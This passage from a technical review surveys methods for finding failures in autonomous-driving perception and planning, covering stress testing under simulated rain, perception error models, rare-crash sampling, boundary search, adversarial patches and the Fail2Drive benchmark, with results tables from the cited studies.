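| None, none | 0 | No | 0.64 | −10.45 |
| None, light | 10 | No | 0.12 | −12.12 |
| Light, light | 20 | Yes | 0.0225 | −3.79 |
| None, heavy | 25 | Yes | 0.04 | −3.22 |
| Heavy, heavy | 50 | Yes | 0.0025 | −5.99 |

The most likely way to cause the failure is heavy rain in one scan. Light rain in both scans would cause the same failure and remove fewer points, but it is less likely. A search for the most severe failure would find heavy rain in both scans, which is 16 times less likely than heavy rain in only one.

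In this example, the penalty α must exceed ln(0.64/0.04), or about 2.77. With α = 2, the total for no rain would be −2.45, better than any failure, and the program would learn not to disturb the tracker. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, describe a related problem in which a program rewarded for likely disturbances may learn to choose only those and never find a failure. They solved some of these cases with Go-Explore, an algorithm designed for problems in which rewards give little guidance.

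If the search finds the true optimum, no other failing sequence is more probable. But Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) warn in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* that the search may settle on a sequence that is better only than similar ones. The method also requires accurate models of everything that acts in the scene.

### Simulated rain on recorded laser scans

*How Do We Fail?* (Delecki, Itkina and colleagues, 2022) adapted the method to test LiDAR perception in bad weather, under the name Perception Adaptive Stress Testing (PAST). In the system under test, PointPillars detected objects in each scan, AB3DMOT linked the detections into tracks over time, and CoverNet predicted each vehicle's path by choosing from a fixed set.

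The researchers used LISA, a physics-based program that simulates how rain, fog and snow scatter laser light, but they tested only rain. Given a rain rate, LISA randomly removes some points, adds errors to the measured distances of others, and creates false points where raindrops reflect the laser. The researchers modified LISA to report the likelihood of each disturbance and to accept a seed, a number that fixes its random choices. PAST searches over sequences of seeds with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible sequences and spends more time on promising branches.

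The scans came from 123 clear-weather scenes in nuScenes, each 20 seconds long. Because PAST alters recorded scans, it is an open-loop test, and a failure is a large perception error, not a hazard. In the rain experiments, Delecki and colleagues counted two kinds:

- **Tracking failure:** the estimated position of a vehicle is wrong by more than 2 m, or the tracker loses the vehicle.
- **Prediction failure:** all five of CoverNet's most confident paths end more than 15 m from where the vehicle actually went.

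They ignored failures that also occurred without rain.

### The failures PAST found

The researchers first tried a simpler disturbance on one car that was turning left. Each laser point on the car had a 10% chance of disappearing. If n of m points disappear, the likelihood is

p = 0.1ⁿ × 0.9ᵐ⁻ⁿ

Each additional missing point makes the disturbance nine times less likely, so the most likely failure here is the one with the fewest missing points. PAST found a failure with 15 points missing from a single scan. The detector got the car's heading wrong by almost 180°, and CoverNet then predicted that the car would drive the opposite way. For comparison, a modified version of Iterative Salience Occlusion (ISO), an adversarial attack that removes the points a detector relies on most, removed 112 points.

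They then ran PAST with simulated rain on all 123 scenes. They compared it with ISO and with a random search that used the same rain model and the same number of attempts.

| Method | Rain rate | Failures counted | Scenes with a failure | Average observations before failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO | No rain; removes points | Tracking and prediction | 69.1% | 5.8 |
| Random search | 20–40 mm/h | Tracking and prediction | 25.1% | 12.2 |
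| PAST | 20–40 mm/h | Tracking and prediction | 51.2% | 7.5 |
| Random search | 5–15 mm/h | Tracking and prediction | 22.1% | 13.9 |
| PAST | 5–15 mm/h | Tracking and prediction | 31.7% | 8.6 |
| Random search | 5–15 mm/h | Prediction only | 21.9% | 16.5 |
| PAST | 5–15 mm/h | Prediction only | 29.3% | 9.5 |

In heavy rain, PAST found failures in twice as many scenes as random search did, but its advantage was smaller in lighter rain. When both tracking and prediction failures counted, every failure was in tracking, because the tracker failed before a bad prediction could develop. ISO found no prediction failures even when searching only for them.

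In one scene, the recording car was waiting at a traffic light when the vehicle to its left pulled away. With the simulated rain, that vehicle appeared to turn right, across the recording car's path. A self-driving car might brake sharply in response, but the experiment could not test this.

Delecki and colleagues say PAST finds likely failures with smaller disturbances than the baselines. Whether this holds against ISO depends on the measure. ISO removed 8.1% of the points on the affected vehicle and PAST removed well under 1%, but PAST changed about 4% of the whole scan and ISO only 0.11%. PAST's disturbances were about the same size as those of random search, but it found failures in more scenes and after fewer observations, and its prediction failures were more likely.

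The likelihoods describe how laser light scatters at a given rain rate. Delecki and colleagues do not describe weighting them by how often that rate occurs, so a failure at 40 mm/h could count as likely even in a dry city.

### Replacing the sensors with a model of their errors

A closed-loop test would show whether such perception errors cause crashes, but simulated images and laser scans differ from real ones. Perception error models avoid this problem by not simulating sensor data. The simulator passes its true list of objects to a statistical model, which adds the kinds of errors a real perception system makes and sends the result to the planner.

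Piazzoni and colleagues proposed this in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), with error models they designed by hand. Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, fitted models to data instead. They define a perception error model by

PEM(W) ≈ W + ℰ

where W is the true list of objects and ℰ is the error. To measure the errors, they ran Apollo's perception software on nuScenes recordings and compared its output with the human labels. They then divided the area around the car into zones, each covering 30° and 10 m of distance, and divided the objects in each zone into four levels of visibility. For each combination, they estimated the probability that Apollo would detect an object, given whether it had detected the object at the previous step. They also estimated the errors in its distance and direction.

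The detector's previous misses matter because misses may come in runs. In the invented pedestrian example, the car crashes if the detector misses the first seven frames. If each frame has an independent 10% chance of a miss, the probability of seven straight misses is 0.1⁷, or one in ten million. If the first frame has a 10% chance of a miss and each miss raises the chance of missing the next frame to 80%, the probability is 0.1 × 0.8⁶, or about 2.6%. The detector can have an overall miss rate of 10% in both cases.

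Piazzoni and colleagues tested Apollo's planner with three error models: one for a camera alone, one for LiDAR alone, and one for camera, LiDAR and radar together. They ran each model 500 times in three scenarios. The table gives the share of runs in which the car came within 1 m of the pedestrian or other vehicle, which they considered as serious as a collision.

| Scenario | Camera | LiDAR | All sensors |
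|---|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian steps into the road | 99.2% | 0% | 0% |
| The car follows a slow vehicle | 61.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Both together | 59.0% | 0% | 0% |

In the pedestrian scenario, the camera model detected the pedestrian about as often as the others, but its position estimates were so inaccurate that Apollo did not predict the collision. Comparing detection rates would not have shown this. Adding a slow vehicle made the pedestrian scenario safer because Apollo drove more slowly with two obstacles ahead.

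The models include only errors on objects that exist, so they cannot make the car brake for something that isn't there. Confirming that the simulated car behaves like a real one would also require physical tests, because the researchers fitted the models to real recordings.

### Estimating the probability of a rare crash

An error model can also help estimate how often a car will crash, although plain random sampling needs too many runs when crashes are rare. With N runs and a crash probability of μ, the relative error of the estimate is about 1/√(Nμ). If μ is one in a million, an error of 1% requires ten billion runs.

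Importance sampling makes crashes more frequent in the simulation, then corrects for having done so:

estimate of μ = (1/N) × Σ p(τ)/q(τ), summed over the runs τ that crash

Here p(τ) is the run's probability under the error model and q(τ) is its probability under the altered model. Suppose the only crashing run has a true probability of one in a million, and the altered model produces it once in ten runs. Each crash then has a weight of 1/100,000. Ten crashes in 100 runs give the correct estimate of one in a million.

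Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022), in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, applied this to automatic braking in CARLA. The test car followed 15 m behind another car at 70 km/h until the lead car braked. The test car braked only when it detected an obstacle within 10 m, and a gap of less than 2 m counted as a crash. The error model was a small neural network fitted to the YOLOv3 detector's results on KITTI's street images. It estimated the chance of detection from the other vehicle's type, position, orientation and occlusion.

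The researchers carried out ten rounds of 100 simulation runs. After each round, they retrained the altered model to make the most dangerous runs more likely, while favouring those that were plausible under the original model. They compared the altered model with plain sampling and with a detector that missed half of all frames at random.

| Method | Runs used for the estimate | Crashes | Estimated crash probability |
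|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Detector with a fixed 50% miss rate | 1,000 | 748 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Adaptive sampling | 100 | 52 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The fixed miss rate caused the most crashes but gave a poor estimate, because its crashes involved extremely unlikely sequences of misses. The adaptive method lowered the detection rate only when the cars were close enough for a miss to matter.

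No independent check of the adaptive estimate is available. Plain sampling would need about 200 trillion runs to produce one crash on average, and 10,000 runs without a crash show only that the crash probability is likely below 0.03%. Searches guided by two other safety measures gave similar estimates, 2.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ and 6.8 × 10⁻¹⁵, but all three searches relied on the same error model.

That model also ignores whether the detector missed the car in the previous frame, so for a given position each miss is independent of the last. If a real detector that misses a car once tends to keep missing it, the true probability could be many orders of magnitude higher, as in the pedestrian example.

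A typical crashing run in the experiment had a probability of about 10⁻¹⁸, thousands of times lower than the estimated probability of a crash, because many different sequences of misses end in a crash. Fixing only the most likely sequence might barely reduce the total risk.

### Sampling a range of failures

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 therefore try to sample the whole range of likely failures with diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compares a diffusion model with the cross-entropy method, which VerifAI also uses. The diffusion model scored higher on density, which measures how closely the samples match common failures (0.89 against 0.64), and on coverage, which measures how much of the range of failures the samples include (0.43 against 0.24). *Robust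 Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) uses such samplers to train a planner to avoid collisions.

Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial truck planner in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, a study supported by Torc Robotics. Another vehicle cut in front of the simulated truck while the researchers added errors to its perceived position. They compared adaptive stress testing with diffusion-based failure sampling (DiFS), which repeatedly generates error sequences, keeps the most dangerous 30%, and retrains its diffusion model on them.

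None of 2,000 plain random runs caused a collision. After 1,000 training runs each, adaptive stress testing caused collisions in 94.6% of 300 test runs and DiFS in about 3%. But DiFS found much more likely failures, with an average log-probability of −1,491 against −2,870 for adaptive stress testing. Adaptive stress testing settled on one pattern and included errors that did not help cause the collision, although it is supposed to find the most likely failure. During tuning, raising α, the penalty for not failing, from 1,000 to 10,000 increased the collision rate from 72% to 96% but lowered the average log-probability from −2,124 to −5,360.

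DiFS caused nine collisions. In four of them, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the collision. Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner.

*Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) gives this kind of guided search a firmer mathematical basis. It multiplies the probability of each sample by e^(βS), where S is a score meant to be higher for more dangerous samples and β sets the strength of the effect. Suppose one run in 1,000 fails, failures score 1 and other runs score 0. With β = 6.9, about half of the samples are failures. The method makes failures more common only if they tend to score higher than safe runs.

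### Where the probabilities come from

Defining the "smallest" disturbance as the most probable one makes the term relevant to safety, unlike defining it by the distance between two images. But engineers then need to know how often each disturbance occurs, which is often unknown for out-of-distribution inputs. They can get the frequency of heavy rain from weather records, and a large fleet could record how often its lenses get dirty. They can't count encounters with objects nobody has thought of, and adversarial inputs have no natural frequency because an attacker chooses when to use them.

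Warner and colleagues assumed an upper limit on sensor errors instead of measuring them. At 50 m, for example, they assumed that the error in the other vehicle's distance had a standard deviation of 2 m. They argue that a sensor with smaller errors should be at least as safe. However, their model draws each error separately, so it would almost never place a vehicle too far to the left for several seconds in a row. A miscalibrated sensor could do that, even if each error was small.

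Error models are least reliable for unfamiliar inputs. Piazzoni and colleagues note that a model can reproduce the effects of rain, fog or night only if the data includes those conditions. Innes and Ramamoorthy's model has no input for weather, so it gives a car the same chance of detection in thick smoke as in clear air. They suggest studying such models on out-of-distribution images in future work.

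A perception error model fitted only to clear days can miss nearly all of the crash risk, even when other conditions are rare. Suppose a detector misses 1% of frames in clear air and 80% in smoke, and a crash takes seven misses in a row. The probability of seven misses in a row is 10⁻¹⁴ in clear air and about 0.21 in smoke. Even if the car meets smoke on only one drive in a million, smoke adds about 2 × 10⁻⁷ to the crash probability per drive, 20 million times the figure for clear air.

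Engineers can still use an error model without knowing how often the errors occur. They can set the errors by hand, as Piazzoni and colleagues did in 2020, to find out how many missed frames the planner can tolerate at each speed. They can then use altered images or laser scans to measure how much smoke makes the detector miss that many frames.

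## Finding the smallest failing change: boundary search and adversarial inputs

Boundary search finds where safe runs turn into crashes, without estimating how often the disturbance occurs. It starts with an input on which the car passes and one on which it fails, then reduces the difference between them until the failure boundary lies between two nearly identical inputs.

### Bisecting one parameter

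Bisection is the simplest method when only one parameter varies. Engineers test the midpoint between a passing value and a failing value, use it to replace the endpoint that gave the same result, and repeat. The invented car from the first section travels at 12 m/s, needs 12 m to stop, and could first detect the pedestrian at 20 m. If the detector misses the pedestrian for the first t seconds, the safety margin is 8 − 12t metres. The car passes at t = 0 and crashes at t = 1.6, so the search starts with those two values.

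| Run | Time missed | Safety margin | Result | The boundary lies between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 s | −1.6 m | Crash | 0 and 0.8 s |
| 2 | 0.4 s | 3.2 m | Safe | 0.4 and 0.8 s |
| 3 | 0.6 s | 0.8 m | Safe | 0.6 and 0.8 s |
| 4 | 0.7 s | −0.4 m | Crash | 0.6 and 0.7 s |
| 5 | 0.65 s | 0.2 m | Safe | 0.65 and 0.7 s |

The true boundary is at two-thirds of a second. Each run halves the interval, so five runs shrink it by a factor of 32. Raising the time from zero in steps of 0.05 s, much as PerturbationDrive raises intensity, would take 14 runs to reach the same precision.

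Bisection always converges on a boundary, but not necessarily the lowest one. If the car fails, passes and fails again as the parameter rises, the search may find the start of the second failing range. With two or more parameters, the boundary is a curve or a surface, and bisection finds only one point on it. The search then has to move along the boundary, either to find the point nearest to an ordinary input or to map as much of the boundary as possible.

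Random traffic can also blur the boundary, because the same settings may lead to different results. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) therefore varies the width of a gap in a CARLA scene, repeats the run with different traffic, and measures the probability that a driving agent tries to pass through. One agent, TFv6, had a clear boundary at which it stopped trying.

### DeepJanus: pairs of roads

*Model-Based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (Riccio and Tonella, 2020) presents DeepJanus, a tool that maps the boundary with many pairs of similar inputs. In its driving experiment, DAVE-2, the steering network from the PerturbationDrive tests, had to keep a car in its lane in the BeamNG simulator. Only the road's curves varied, and they were defined by a set of control points. Every road was flat and had two lanes, and the weather was always clear.

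DeepJanus starts with a road on which the car stays in its lane. It copies the road, moves a control point in one copy, and treats the two roads, m₁ and m₂, as a pair. An evolutionary algorithm then keeps altering one road or the other, with two goals:

maximise f₁ = sparseness − k × dist(m₁, m₂)

minimise f₂ = eval(m₁) × eval(m₂) if this is positive, or −1 otherwise

The function eval returns a safety margin, which is half the lane's width minus the car's greatest distance from the lane centre. The margin is negative when the car leaves the lane. If the two roads' margins are 0.5 and 0.2, f₂ is their product, 0.1. If they are 0.5 and −0.1, the roads lie on opposite sides of the boundary and f₂ takes its best value, −1. Two failing roads also give a positive product, so minimising f₂ steers the search away from pairs deep in failure as well as pairs that are both safe.

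DeepJanus measures the distance between two roads with a weighted Levenshtein distance. The ordinary version counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one word into another, and DeepJanus applies the same idea to points and angles sampled along each road. Sparseness is a pair's distance from the closest pair in an archive of boundary pairs, so f₁ rewards pairs that are unlike those already found. The researchers set k to 0.01 for the driving experiment, which gives variety much more weight than similarity within a pair. When two pairs would be too close together in the archive, DeepJanus keeps the one whose roads are more alike.

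Riccio and Tonella trained a weaker version of DAVE-2 on one winding road and a stronger version on a larger set that included 30 varied roads. They ran DeepJanus ten times on each version and checked the failing roads against American highway guidelines, which recommend a curve radius of at least 47 feet at 15 mph, the test car's speed.

| | Stronger model | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| Failing roads at the boundary | 142 | 229 |
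| Failing roads that met the guideline | 1 | 56 |
| Average distance of passing roads from a straight road | 56.0 | 52.9 |
| Average distance of failing roads from a straight road | 57.2 | 55.6 |

The stronger model failed almost only on roads that violated the road design guideline. The one exception exceeded the guideline's minimum radius by less than half a foot. About a quarter of the weaker model's failing roads met the guideline, so part of its failure boundary lay within conditions the car should handle.

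The models differ less clearly in how far their boundaries lie from a straight road. Riccio and Tonella describe the stronger model's boundary as significantly farther away, but for the failing roads the difference did not meet their own standard for significance (p = 0.093).

The weaker model failed on valid bends that were gentler than those it had trained on, so sharpness alone does not explain its failures. Its training road followed the curve y = 10 sin(x/10), in metres, which has a radius of 10 m (about 33 feet) at each crest. The model had therefore trained on tight bends, but only in one regular pattern.

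The two roads in a DeepJanus pair may be close to each other but far from any ordinary road, so the pair does not necessarily show a minimal perturbation of an ordinary road. To look for one, engineers could choose the failing road in the archive that is closest to a straight road. The distance between that road and the straight one would be an upper bound on the smallest change of shape that makes the car leave its lane.

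### Small errors in the perception output

Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, applied boundary search to the list of objects that the planner receives. They looked for the most accurate list that still led to a collision:

maximise m(ŷ, y) subject to r < 0

Here y is the true sequence of objects, ŷ is the sequence with errors, m is a perception score with a maximum of 1, and r is negative when the car breaks a driving rule. This is a search for the smallest perturbation, with size measured as 1 − m. The errors could shift a vehicle, rotate it or remove it from the list.

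The search has two phases:

1. Hide each vehicle for the whole run to find those whose absence causes a collision. For each of these, use bisection to find the latest start of the gap that still causes a collision, then the earliest end.
2. Restore some of the missed detections at random, with small errors in position and orientation. Keep a change if the perception score rises and the car still crashes.

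The second phase resembles the Boundary Attack, an earlier method for fooling image classifiers. Starting from a failure matters because the planner tolerates most small errors, so random changes to a correct list would rarely cause a crash. The first phase may not find the shortest gap, since a shorter one might exist at an earlier time.

The researchers tested two planners in five CARLA scenarios. They first tuned the system until 100 random samples of typical detector errors caused no collision in any scenario. They drew the samples from a perception error model fitted to BEVFusion, a camera-LiDAR detector, on nuScenes recordings. With no collisions in 100 samples, the true collision rate could still be up to about 3%.

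The table gives results for NDS-t, a version of the nuScenes detection score that also penalises long unbroken gaps in detection. The first two scenarios used a path-following planner and the other three used an optimisation-based planner. Every run in the table ended in a planning failure.

| Scenario | Missed detections after bisection | Missed detections after random search | Average position error | Final NDS-t |
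|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a vehicle | 172 of 465 | 63 of 473 | 0.55 m | 0.88 |
| Following a vehicle that overtakes | 69 of 682 | 35 of 709 | 0.05 m | 0.98 |
| Overtaking a stationary vehicle | 63 of 341 | 2 of 341 | 0.21 m | 0.97 |
| Turning right | 70 of 817 | 6 of 813 | 0.14 m | 0.98 |
| Turning left | 48 of 378 | 1 of 384 | 0.12 m | 0.97 |

In the left turn, one missed detection and position errors averaging 12 cm were enough to cause a failure. The errors clustered around the moments when the car was close to another vehicle, so they had little effect on the score for the whole run. In some runs, successive small shifts in a vehicle's detected position caused tracking errors.

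Most of the failing sequences scored above the 99th percentile of BEVFusion's scores on held-out nuScenes scenes. The artificial errors had an advantage in this comparison because they included no false detections or errors in object size, both of which lower a real detector's score. The other vehicles also followed fixed paths, so they could not react to the test car. Sadeghi and colleagues saw very little difference when they simulated these reactions, but their scenarios involved little interaction. The experiment is still strong evidence that a high average perception score does not guarantee safe planning.

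### Adversarial patches in CARLA-GeAR

Most tests with adversarial inputs fix the size of the change and look for the largest error, instead of looking for the smallest change that causes a failure:

maximise error(δ) subject to d(δ) ≤ ε

Running such a test with a single limit ε shows only how badly the model can fail within that limit. Repeating it with smaller and smaller limits would approach the failure boundary.

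CARLA-GeAR, which Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues (2024) presented in *CARLA-GEAR*, generates images of adversarial patches, patterns that make a vision model err when they appear in its view. The tests assume an attacker who knows the model's internal workings and controls a billboard, two billboards or the back of a truck. Each test has three steps:

1. Place a camera car at random positions near the surface and save 100 images without a patch, along with the correct answers from the simulator.
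2. Use those images to optimise a patch against one model.
3. Put the patch in the simulated scene, so that CARLA renders it with realistic perspective and light, and save 50 test images.

The tool also produces test sets of the same scenes with a random patch and with no patch, so engineers can separate the effect of the adversarial pattern from that of an ordinary colourful billboard.

Nesti and colleagues tested seven networks in ten situations. The networks performed four tasks: labelling pixels, detecting objects in an image, locating objects in 3D with two cameras, and estimating depth. The effect of the patches depended heavily on the model and the place. In results from an earlier draft of the paper, patches on one pair of billboards reduced the average precision of Stereo R-CNN, a 3D detector, from 45.4 to 12.2 and raised the error of AdaBins, a depth network, from about 13 m to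 27 m. For DDRNet, which labels pixels, the patches changed accuracy by less than two percentage points in six of the ten situations.

Defences that mask suspicious parts of the image sometimes did more harm than the patch when the patch did little damage. All three patch-detection methods performed poorly in the truck scene and at two of the billboards. In some scenes, the patch visibly affected the output but barely changed average precision for ordinary object detection, so Nesti and colleagues call for more suitable measures.

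CARLA-GeAR uses a driving simulator, but its tests are open-loop. Other researchers have tested defences on CARLA images in a similar way. *Embodied Active Defense* (2024) reuses one of CARLA-GeAR's billboard scenes, and *AD²* (2026) adds three kinds of attack to images recorded along a driving agent's route. For CARLA-GeAR, Nesti and colleagues left out heavy rain, night and fog because their models had not been trained on them, so their results don't show how adversarial inputs affect perception in those conditions.

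### Bounded changes to six cameras

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Black-Box Evaluation Framework for Semantic Robustness in Bird’s Eye View Detection*, searched for the worst case among changes that resemble camera problems. The detectors in their study combine images from six cameras into a map of objects seen from above. The search is "black-box", meaning that it uses only the detector's outputs. It can alter each camera's image in three ways, within these limits:

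- **Colour:** brightness and saturation change by up to 0.3 and hue by up to 54°.
- **Scale and position:** the image stretches, shrinks or moves by up to 10% of its size.
- **Motion blur:** the strength stays fixed, while the angle and direction vary.

Each of the six images has four settings for scale and position, which gives 24 parameters to search. Average precision is a poor guide for this search because it may not change until a detection becomes too inaccurate to count. Wang and colleagues instead add up the distance from each real object to the nearest detection of the same class, capped for each object, so that small errors raise the total gradually. Their algorithm, SimpleDIRECT, divides the range of settings into boxes, tests the centre of each, and subdivides the boxes that look most promising.

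The table gives mean average precision (from 0 to 1) on a small part of nuScenes after up to 2,500 tries per frame.

| Detector | Unaltered | Colour | Scale and position | Motion blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolarFormer, larger version | 0.429 | 0.329 | 0.119 | 0.272 |
| PolarFormer, smaller version | 0.367 | 0.282 | 0.149 | 0.229 |
| DETR3D | 0.313 | 0.227 | 0.129 | 0.169 |
| PETR, VoVNet 800 version | 0.341 | 0.155 | 0.069 | 0.010 |
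| BEVDet | 0.300 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

PolarFormer was the most robust overall, but both versions lost more than half their precision when the images changed scale and position. BEVDet scored exactly zero for all three kinds of change, although it had coped well with random corruptions in earlier work. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on altered images may have made it less reliable. The zero scores are unusual enough to need an independent check.

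Searching found worse cases than a fixed test did, although the SimpleDIRECT search algorithm often had only a modest advantage over random search. One version of PETR correctly located an average of 38.4 objects on five unaltered frames. With blur, that average fell to 36.0 at a fixed extreme setting, 23.6 at the worst of 2,000 random settings, and 21.4 at the worst setting SimpleDIRECT found. With changes to scale and position, it fell to 19.6 using random search and 14.4 using SimpleDIRECT.

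The harmful settings also kept working as the scene changed. Wang and colleagues optimised them on 300 of the 6,019 validation frames and reused each one on the frames that followed, usually 19. The detection score of a small version of BEVFormer fell from 0.132 to between 0.006 and 0.007, whereas choosing the worst of five random settings for every frame never lowered it below 0.112. Since nuScenes labels frames half a second apart, one setting could disrupt detection for about ten seconds. A version of BEVFormer that also used earlier frames lost a smaller share of its score, which fell from 0.370 to 0.181 in the worst case.

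The search can choose a different change for each camera. A new camera model would probably shift the colours of all six images similarly, while a loose mount would move only one image. Some of the worst cases may therefore have no single physical cause. Limiting the search to changes that one cause could produce would make the results easier to apply to real cars.

### Three meanings of a small change

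Minimal pixel changes are the least useful for judging how a perception system will perform in natural conditions. An optimiser can choose millions of pixel values separately, creating patterns that fog or a dirty lens will almost never produce. These changes are still useful for testing the system against an attacker who can alter the image.

Riccio and Tonella compared two classifiers of handwritten digits, one 99.1% accurate and the other 84.3% accurate. DLFuzz, a tool that alters pixels, found failing images at almost the same average distance from a standard digit for both classifiers. DeepJanus changed the shapes of the pen strokes instead, and its failing images were significantly farther from the standard digit for the better classifier. People could still read 82 of 90 failing digits from the weaker classifier's boundary, but only 69 of 90 from the better one's.

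If the simulator is realistic, a minimal change to scene parameters is the most useful kind for judging whether a failure could occur in natural conditions. Engineers can compare a bend that causes a failure with a road-building guideline, or a fog density that causes one with weather records. The bird's-eye-view test falls between changing pixels and changing scene parameters, because it alters finished images but describes the changes with a few meaningful settings, such as a shift of 10%. Engineers could compare that shift with how far a camera moves in its mount.

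Finding the smallest change to perception outputs that causes a failure shows how much error the planner can tolerate. Engineers still need altered images or laser scans to find out which conditions, such as weather, produce such errors. The detector may also never make the smallest error found by the search.

### Whether worst cases matter if they are rare

A common objection to these searches is that the inputs they find hardly ever occur. Sadeghi and colleagues found some support for this when they randomly changed their failing error sequences. The share that still caused a crash dropped quickly while the perception scores stayed high, so the failures were fairly isolated. Physical attacks can also be notably less effective than digital ones, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (Nesti et al., 2022) reported after testing a printed billboard outdoors.

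How often an input occurs naturally is the wrong measure for deliberate attacks, because the attacker chooses when to put up the billboard. The weaker results outdoors are a better reason for doubt, but they apply only to the patches and models in that study.

For accidental failures, the objection is right about any single input, but the probabilities of many unlikely failures can add up, as they did in Innes and Ramamoorthy's braking experiment. Under the error model, Sadeghi and colleagues' failing sequences were fairly likely compared with ordinary detector errors, but the researchers could not calculate the total probability of such failures, so they could not show whether it was above or below an acceptable limit.

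The distance to the nearest failure doesn't show how often a detector will fail. Suppose two detectors first fail when visibility drops to 80 m. One fails in all thicker fog, while the other fails only between 79 and 80 m. Their minimal perturbations are the same, but a car using the first detector is in danger far more often. Engineers can tell the two apart by testing many inputs around each failure and recording how many also fail.

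Even an isolated failure can reveal a fault worth fixing, such as a tracker that a series of small position errors can mislead. When a search finds almost only unrealistic inputs, as it did for the stronger lane-keeping model, that is useful evidence in the car's favour.

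## Unfamiliar objects on paired routes: Fail2Drive

A search in a simulator can vary only what the simulator contains, and developers often train driving models on the same content. CARLA has a small set of objects and scripted scenarios, and its main benchmarks reuse scenarios that models have trained on, so a model can score well by memorising patterns, such as changing lanes whenever a particular construction sign appears. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) introduces a closed-loop benchmark of new objects, layouts and behaviours to measure how much performance depends on such patterns.

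### Ordinary and shifted routes

Fail2Drive has 100 pairs of short routes, averaging 219 m per route, on a large CARLA map called Town 13. The ordinary route in each pair uses only standard CARLA content, and the shifted route adds one deliberate change at the same place. The road, starting positions and traffic stay the same.

Fail2Drive has 17 classes of change. Some introduce new objects, including 17 kinds of animal and large walls printed with photographs of roads. Others rearrange familiar objects, for example by parking a car at an odd angle or removing the warning sign from a construction site. A third group requires behaviour that standard CARLA data rarely contains, such as waiting at a fully blocked road. The rest, such as a construction site in the opposite lane, require no reaction and reveal models that overreact.

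Of the five OOD types, Fail2Drive tests novelties and distributional shifts, and does not test noise or sensor anomalies. The printed walls are deceptive, but they are not adversarial inputs because nobody optimised the pictures against a model.

The benchmark's rules forbid training on its routes, scenarios or objects but allow general pretraining on other images. One of the tested models, SimLingo, builds on a vision-language model that was probably trained on pictures of deer, so it may already recognize a deer even though it hasn't been trained to brake for one.

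### A worked pair of scores

The driving score is the percentage of the route that the car completes, multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction. *SafeDrive* (2026) lists the factors in this scoring system, which include 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle and 0.70 for running a red light. Ling, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BLUE*, give the formula for the effect of the shift:

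change = 100 × (shifted score − ordinary score) / ordinary score

In an invented pair of routes, a parked van partly blocks the lane on the ordinary route, and the same van is parked at an angle on the shifted route. The first car in the table passes the van on the ordinary route but clips it on the shifted one. The second car does the same and also runs a red light on both routes.

| | Ordinary score | Shifted score | Change in score | Ordinary route | Shifted route |
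|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First car | 100 | 60 | −40% | Success | Failure |
| Second car | 70 | 42 | −40% | Failure | Failure |

The red light lowers both of the second car's scores by the same factor, so it cancels out, leaving only the effect of turning the van. A benchmark without ordinary routes would give this car 42 points and could not separate the two faults. The success rate is less informative here because it stays the same when the second car fails both routes.

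A single pair can also mislead by chance. *Beyond Infraction Scores* reports that five runs of one CARLA scene with the same traffic settings produced two different outcomes, with scores of 53.7 and 32.2. Gerstenecker and colleagues averaged three runs of the benchmark for each model.

### The drop in scores

Fail2Drive tests seven learned models and a rule-based expert extended to handle the new scenes. PlanT 2.0 and the expert receive the true positions of objects from the simulator, so they do not need perception. Each cell gives the result on the ordinary routes, then on the shifted ones.

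| Model | Input | Driving score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 24.7 → 24.5 | 39.1% → 31.4% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 47.5 → 44.0 | 36.3% → 27.6% |
| Orion | Six cameras | 53.0 → 51.2 | 52.0% → 46.0% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 74.1 → 67.1 | 70.7% → 56.7% |
| SimLingo | One camera | 82.6 → 71.7 | 79.3% → 55.0% |
| TransFuser++ (TF++) | Camera and LiDAR | 83.3 → 75.4 | 78.5% → 61.1% |
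| PlanT 2.0 | True object positions | 87.8 → 73.3 | 85.0% → 58.0% |
| Rule-based expert | True object positions | 95.6 → 94.0 | 97.0% → 95.3% |

Gerstenecker and colleagues report that the learned models' success rates fell by an average of 22.8% in relative terms. Their average success rate fell by 15 percentage points, from 63% to 48%. Their driving scores fell by an average of 8.6%, also in relative terms.

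The success rate falls further than the driving score because a single collision fails a route but may reduce its driving score by only 40%. *PlanT 2.0* (2025), which introduced the model of that name, notes that the success rate does not depend on how severe a failure is. *AutoAgent0* (2026) lists timeouts, blockages and leaving the planned route as failures, alongside collisions and traffic violations.

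TCP's driving score barely changed because it was already very low, so a small drop is not always a sign of robustness. The expert's results are more useful because they show that nearly all the shifted routes can be completed.

### The shifts that hurt most

Gerstenecker and colleagues examined the four strongest learned models more closely: HiP-AD, SimLingo, TF++ and PlanT 2.0. They combined driving score and success rate using the harmonic mean, which is low if either is low.

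| What the shifted route requires | Example | Average change in combined score |
|---|---|---|
| An unfamiliar behaviour | Wait at a fully blocked road | −53.6% |
| Steering around something unfamiliar | Pass a car parked at an odd angle | −33.6% |
| Braking for something unfamiliar | Stop for an animal | −7.2% |
| No reaction | Pass a construction site in the opposite lane | −4.4% |

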